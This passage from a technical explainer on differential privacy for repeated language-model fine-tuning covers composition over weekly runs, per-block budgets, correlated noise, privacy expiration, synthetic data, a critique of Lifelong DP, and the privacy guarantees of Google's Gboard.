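| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

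Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The smaller batches more than tripled the proved ε but hardly changed the heuristic, the measured leakage or the model's quality. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. This suggests that part of the benefit of large batches, a standard recommendation for private training, may be a lower proved ε rather than better protection against someone who sees only the final model.

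The measured values were about a third of the heuristic ones, so these tests show only that current attacks stay below the heuristic, not that it is accurate. Steinke and colleagues found stronger support for the heuristic in a simulation. They added a constant canary gradient to a dataset whose other gradients were all zero, and ran the procedure 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it. The measured ε came close to the heuristic except when there were very few steps. A general guarantee for the final model therefore can't be much lower than the heuristic.

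### Where the heuristic fails

A guaranteed ε might have to be higher, however, because the heuristic sometimes underestimates the leakage. This can happen when training includes a common penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty weakens both the canary's trace and the noise, and the two effects nearly cancel. With three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the heuristic gave ε = 2.22 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but the true value was at least 2.27. Steinke and colleagues found that, across a wide range of settings, this penalty raised ε by at most about 3% above the largest heuristic value for the same number of steps or fewer.

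The heuristic fails completely in other cases. In one, the penalty makes each step shift the values stored in the weights by one position and multiply them by a large number. The final weights then contain a separate noisy record of every step, and later noise is too small to obscure the earlier records. An attacker who sees only the last snapshot can recover almost everything he would have learned from watching the whole run, so the composed ε is nearly exact.

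That penalty is very unrealistic, but Steinke and colleagues achieved the same result without one by designing a non-linear model and choosing the rest of the training data so that the weights stored the history of the run. The lower bound from their audit matched the composed ε. They report that Annamalai independently reached a similar conclusion in 2024, using a quite different construction based on a non-convex loss.

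A firm is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but a theorem about all non-convex models has to cover it, so the theorem can't give a lower ε in general just because the earlier steps are hidden. A better bound for language models would need an assumption that rules out such behaviour and can be checked for a real training run.

### One secret through many private runs

None of these experiments tracked one secret through successive private fine-tuning runs of a large language model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared small language models before and after an update. The private audit by Jagielski and colleagues covered one update of an image classifier. Michel and colleagues audited a longer sequence, but their canary was included in only one phase. The Gemma 2 test covered only the final model from a single run.

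These results therefore don't show how quickly an attacker's real chance of success grows when the same ticket enters training every week. Testing each snapshot separately wouldn't show this either, because every test could miss a leak that becomes detectable when the snapshots are combined. Suppose one run leaks only μ = 0.1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker detects the ticket 1.3% of the time, which an audit would struggle to distinguish from chance. If the evidence from 52 runs adds up as composition allows, μ reaches 0.72 and the detection rate rises to 5.4%.

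In a direct test, the auditor would plant the same canaries in every run, save all the snapshots and combine the evidence from them. The auditor would also need matching sequences of runs without the canaries, or many canaries, each included or omitted at random. For the customer with the recovery code, the test should also measure extraction, because most attacks on sequences of snapshots only detect whether a record was in the training data.

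### Does withdrawing old versions justify a smaller ε?

For a language model, it doesn't matter whether an attacker sees every version or only the latest. The firm has no theorem that gives a smaller ε for the last snapshot alone, and Steinke and colleagues themselves say that their heuristic is not a substitute for one. The firm also can't establish that nobody saved the old snapshots' weights or answers.

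The firm's second model, which sorts tickets by urgency, may be different. If the team trains only a final layer on fixed features, with a suitable penalty on large weights, the loss can be strongly convex. The team could use a hidden-state theorem if its training procedure meets the theorem's other conditions and nobody has seen the earlier versions.

Withdrawing old snapshots of the assistant is still worthwhile, because it stops new attackers from making the comparisons that worked best in the experiments. The firm can describe this benefit separately from the guarantee. For a run like the Gemma 2 one with batches of 512, it would state ε = 26 as the proved limit. It could add that a heuristic for an attacker with only the final model gives ε = 6.0 and that an audit measured 2.0.

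## How can a model be kept up to date within a fixed budget?

The firm has to plan its updates around the total it can prove, because withdrawing old snapshots doesn't let it prove a smaller ε. Suppose it wants to hold every ticket's total at μ = 1 for a year of weekly runs, and every run uses every ticket. The composition rule then limits each run to a μ of about 0.14. For the plain Gaussian mechanism, that takes about 7.2 times as much noise as a single run with μ = 1. Random sampling makes the increase slightly smaller. For DP-SGD, by the central limit estimate, raising σ from 1 to about 5.5 would cut μ by the same factor.

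A model can tolerate more noise if each training step also uses more data. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models for Google's phone keyboard and raised σ from 0.54 to 7 and the number of phones in each round from 500 to 6,500. The noise in the average update hardly changed, and accuracy stayed similar or improved slightly. But larger rounds use the same phones more often. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone can go at most about 153 rounds between uses. This approach therefore suits organisations with a lot of data.

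The firm has several other options, each with a different cost.

| Approach | Total for one ticket | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More noise in every run | Fixed for a planned number of runs | Less accurate models |
| A budget for each block of data | Fixed indefinitely | Old tickets drop out |
| Runs only when the data have grown enough | Fixed indefinitely | Updates become rarer |
| Correlated noise | Fixed for a planned schedule | Each ticket must be used rarely |
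| Privacy expiration | Grows with the ticket's age | Old tickets lose protection |
| Private synthetic tickets | Fixed after one run | Later models inherit the first run's errors |

### A budget for each block

Lécuyer and colleagues gave each block of data in Sage its own privacy budget because, with a single budget for the whole stream, each model uses up some of the budget for all the data, including data that arrives later. A company would eventually have to stop training even on new records.

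The Sage paper considers two simpler remedies. A company could train privately on each block of data and average the results, but it would have to add noise once per block and would lose much of the benefit of sampling small batches from a large dataset. Or it could use each block for only one model, but large models would have too little data. Sage avoids both problems by letting a training run combine many blocks. The privacy loss for the whole stream is the largest total loss of any single block.

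Suppose a block holds one week of tickets and the firm retires it after 12 runs. Each run can have μ = 1/√12, or about 0.29, which takes 3.5 times as much noise as μ = 1. Using each block only once would avoid the extra noise but leave each run with a twelfth of the tickets. The 12-week window gives better accuracy. If every step uses all the available tickets, the added noise is 3.5 times as large but is divided by 12 times as many tickets, so the average gradient has about 3.5 times less noise.

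A team rarely knows in advance how much budget a good model needs. Sage starts with a small budget and a short window of data, then runs a differentially private test of the model's quality. If the test can't confirm that the model meets its target, Sage doubles either the budget or the amount of data and trains again. The final attempt uses at most twice the smallest sufficient budget, and the failed attempts together use no more than the final one, so the whole search uses at most about four times that minimum.

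### Waiting until the data have grown

A firm that wants to keep all its tickets can instead update less often. Monthly runs would need 3.5 times the noise of a single run, and weekly runs 7.2 times. This only postpones the problem, because the total privacy loss still grows with every run.

In *Differential Privacy for Growing Databases*, Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018) keep the total ε within a fixed budget by rerunning the analysis only when the database has grown by a set factor, with a smaller ε each time. For example, the firm could train with ε = 0.5 on one million tickets, 0.25 on two million and 0.125 on four million. If ε keeps halving, the total never exceeds 1, however many runs follow. The accuracy of many private computations depends on ε multiplied by the number of records, which stays at 500,000 in this example.

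However, the intervals between runs grow. If 20,000 tickets arrive each week, the second run happens after 50 weeks, the third after 150 and the fourth after 350.

Cummings and colleagues shorten the intervals by using a smaller growth factor, which sacrifices some accuracy. For one method of answering many counting questions, the error bound rises from about (1/εn)^(1/3) for a fixed database of n records to (1/εn)^(1/5) for a growing one. If εn = 100,000 and we ignore the other factors in the bound, it rises from about 2% to 10%.

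They also analyse a version that reruns after every new record. Its error still falls as the data grow, but much more slowly. With a million records, its error bound is roughly that of a single analysis of 1,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The privacy guarantees of both versions hold for any private method, but the accuracy results require a method with a proved error bound, which language-model fine-tuning lacks.

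### Noise that cancels earlier noise

DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, and this noise accumulates in the weights. Correlated-noise methods such as DP-FTRL subtract part of the earlier noise at later steps.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose each weekly update is a single step, and consider only the direction in which one ticket pushes the weights, scaled so that the ticket can change a week's gradient sum by at most 1. In week t, the program draws fresh noise z_t and releases

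x_t = g_t + z_t − ½·z_(t−1),

where g_t is the sum of that week's gradients. The weights depend on the running total of these releases. After t weeks, the noise in that total is z_t + ½·(z₁ + … + z_(t−1)), so every draw except the latest counts only half.

An attacker can undo the correlation. He starts with y₁ = x₁ and then calculates y_t = x_t + ½·y_(t−1) each week, which gives

y_t = z_t + g_t + ½·g_(t−1) + ¼·g_(t−2) + …

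The noise in these values is independent again, but a ticket now contributes to the value for the week it was used and to every later value, with strengths 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Their combined strength is √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or about 1.15, so the standard deviation of each draw must be 15% larger to keep μ at 1. Even so, after 52 weeks the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 4.3, compared with 7.2 for independent noise. Subtracting 80% of the previous draw instead of half would lower it to 2.9.

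*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this idea, called matrix factorisation. It writes the calculation of the running totals as a matrix A and splits A into a product BC. In the example, C holds the strengths 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The program adds the noise C⁻¹Z to the gradients G, where Z is independent noise. This gives the same privacy guarantee as releasing CG + Z. Researchers look for the C that gives the most accurate training for a given μ.

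The benefit depends on how often the program uses each ticket. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the total after 52 weeks, with μ = 1 for the whole year.

| When one ticket is used | Independent noise | Half of the previous draw subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 12 times, four weeks apart | 25 | 16 |
| 12 times, in successive weeks | 25 | 24 |
| Every week | 52 | 53 |

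A ticket used every week can change the final total by 52. Keeping μ at 1 then requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 52 in that total, so no choice of correlation can help. The method works best when the program uses each ticket a few times, with long gaps between uses.

The whole year of updates then counts as one mechanism, so the firm can't calculate its total privacy loss by treating the runs as independent. It has to set the limits on each ticket's use in advance. It also has to carry the old noise from one run to the next and keep it secret, since anyone who learned it could subtract it from the earlier releases.

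### When one new ticket shifts all the others

The example assumes that each ticket belongs to a known week. If the program instead fills batches of 5,000 in order of arrival, one extra ticket pushes the last ticket of its batch into the next one, and every later batch changes in the same way. But the standard analysis of correlated noise assumes that two neighbouring streams differ at only one position.

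Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation*, studied the effect on running counts. They proved that if the noise doesn't depend on the data, as in matrix factorisation, the error must grow at least roughly as fast as the cube root of the number of steps. Under the usual definition of neighbours, it grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. They also built a counter that restores this slow growth. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, two standard counters had three and nine times the error of the new one when all three limited a simple attack to the same small advantage.

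*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for model training by randomising the batch boundaries. A program holds incoming records in a buffer and releases them in batches of random size between U and 2U, so that adding or removing one record changes at most two neighbouring batches. To cover both changes, the training method must run with half the ε and a smaller δ. The guarantee applies to all the released snapshots and their timing, even if people write different tickets in response to earlier snapshots.

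The buffer causes delay, because U grows as the buffer's own ε and δ shrink. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the buffer, the formulas give a U of about 28 and a backlog of several hundred records after a million arrivals, ignoring constants. A firm with thousands of tickets a week would hardly notice the delay.

Assigning tickets to runs by date avoids the shift without needing a buffer. But if the firm also caps the number of tickets per week and moves any excess to the next week, the shift returns.

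### Letting protection fade

Some information becomes less sensitive as it ages. Someone's location a minute ago, for example, may be more sensitive than their location last week. Privacy expiration allows an item of age d to have a privacy loss of up to g(d)·ε, where g never decreases as d grows. The firm chooses how quickly g rises.

If a firm publishes a running count every week and adds fresh noise worth ε each time, an item's privacy loss after d releases is dε. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that shares noise between releases, so that the loss grows only as (2·log₂(d + 1) + 2)·ε. After 52 releases the loss is about 13ε instead of 52ε, although it is higher than with fresh noise over the first eight releases. The error is of the same order as with fresh noise. For a count over T steps, allowing the loss to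 grow logarithmically lowers the error to the order of log T/ε, compared with log² T/ε for the best known methods with a constant guarantee.

These results are for running counts, not fine-tuning. Expiration is also a poor fit for the recovery code, because leaking the code would do as much harm after a year as on the first day. It would suit the code if the firm replaced every customer's code each quarter, since old codes would no longer work, but an illness mentioned in a ticket may stay sensitive for life.

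Andersson, Pagh and colleagues distinguish expiration from refreshing the budget. A company that refreshes the budget resets a person's account after a set time, regardless of how much has already been used. If the company then reuses the old data, the worst-case privacy loss is multiplied by the number of resets.

### Pay once, then reuse

The firm can also use the whole budget on a single run and never return to the original tickets. It trains a generator with μ = 1, uses it to generate synthetic tickets, and trains every later update on those. Everything after the first run is post-processing, as in *RewardDS*, so later runs need no added noise and the total stays at μ = 1 after 52 updates or 520.

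The firm can handle new tickets the same way. Each week it trains a generator on that week's tickets alone, adds the output to an archive of synthetic text and fine-tunes the assistant on the whole archive. The firm uses each original ticket in only one private run, but what it learned from the ticket stays available indefinitely. The total privacy loss still grows for a customer who keeps writing.

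The main drawback is lower quality. A week's tickets are a small dataset, so they need more noise than a year's tickets would for the same guarantee. Private models also tend to lose rare facts and get details wrong, and synthetic tickets pass those errors on to every later model. If the firm finds that a generator missed an important product fault, going back to the original tickets uses more of those tickets' privacy budget.

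### Does "Lifelong DP" stop the budget from growing?

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong DP*, claim a single ε that holds however many tasks a model learns, even if it replays old examples so as not to forget them. They accept that the privacy losses of successive tasks add up under ordinary training when an attacker sees the model after each task. Their algorithm, L2DP-ML, is meant to prevent this in three ways:

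- Each record belongs to only one task.
- Replayed examples come from fixed batches that don't overlap.
- The program draws its noise once, before the first task, and trains on the perturbed data from then on.

If the perturbed data were differentially private, ε would stay fixed, because parallel composition would cover tasks with separate records and replaying the perturbed examples would be post-processing. Like other methods that incur the privacy loss only once, this wouldn't help a firm that keeps returning to its original tickets.

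However, the way the algorithm reuses its noise undermines the argument. As written, it draws one noise vector for the inputs and adds the same scaled copy of it to every record in a task. Subtracting one perturbed record from another cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between the originals. Changing one of those originals would change this difference with certainty, so no finite ε can hold for the perturbed data. This is not in itself an attack, because attackers see the trained models and not the perturbed records. But the claim that later training uses no more of the privacy budget relies on the perturbed data being private.

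Lai and colleagues present the single draw as a safeguard, because several noisy versions of the same data would reveal more than one version does. That is true of a single batch, but batches with different records need independent noise. Drawing fresh noise for every record would fix this step, but the noise in the average of a million records would be about 1,000 times as large, because it would have to hide each record separately instead of hiding its effect on a sum.

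*Lifelong DP* also defines neighbouring datasets as ones that can differ by one record in every task, but its argument covers only one record in one task. If a customer had a record in each of 20 tasks, the 20 privacy losses would still add up under ordinary composition. The paper therefore doesn't show that a firm can reuse private data indefinitely at a fixed ε.

### What Google's keyboard guarantees cover

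Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case of repeated private training in a product. Its language models have had formal privacy guarantees since 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Since 2023, Google has required differential privacy for every new neural language model in Gboard.

The privacy unit is a device, so someone whose two phones both take part has a weaker guarantee than someone with one. A timer on each phone stops it from taking part again for a set period, which is between one and six days in the models that Xu and colleagues describe. They use the training logs to find the most rounds any phone could have joined and the shortest gap between two of those rounds, then calculate ρ from both numbers. ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, which corresponds to ε from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

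Each of these guarantees covers a single training run. They do not account for tuning the settings, choosing the final version, or the total privacy loss over successive models. The Spanish next-word model of 2022 had ρ = 0.81, and its replacement had ρ = 0.35. By the composition rule, a phone that took part in training both has a total ρ of up to 1.16. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that gives an ε of about 10.5, compared with about 5.4 for the new model alone.

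Privacy losses also add up across models trained in parallel on data from the same phones. German phones could contribute to both a next-word model (ρ = 0.48) and a model that ranks possible words during typing (ρ = 0.89), for a total of ρ = 1.37. Smart Compose, which suggests longer phrases, adds nothing to this total because it reuses the next-word model without further training.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new training system for the keyboard. Each phone now uploads encrypted training data instead of calculating updates itself. Only approved programs can decrypt the data, inside protected areas of Google's servers called trusted execution environments. Google publishes these programs in a log, so outsiders can check how they add noise. The privacy guarantee still depends on the security of the hardware, which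 has known weaknesses.

Several features of the system help enforce a budget. A sample program in the paper stops if its calculated ρ exceeds 0.58. If a run crashes, the system lets it resume only from a point after its last published result, so that an operator can't repeat a round with fresh noise and compare the two results. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example, although the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

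Collecting the uploads before training begins also lets the program space out each phone's contributions. The next table compares the old and new systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone could join | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between them, in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| σ needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

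As in the weekly example, fewer and more widely spaced uses reduce the noise. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 did about as well as the existing model, which had ρ = 0.641, on typing speed and corrections. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest models trained this way so far have 10 million weights, far fewer than a typical chat assistant.

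Daly and colleagues report a separate ρ for each model but no total for phones that help to train several. Key expiry doesn't limit that total, because the guarantee is for the phone, and a phone can send a new upload for the next model after its old one is retired. With Gaussian noise, ρ = 0.215 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.66. A phone that contributed to two such models would have a total μ of 0.93, and a third would raise it to 1.14, above the limit of 1 that the firm set for its tickets.
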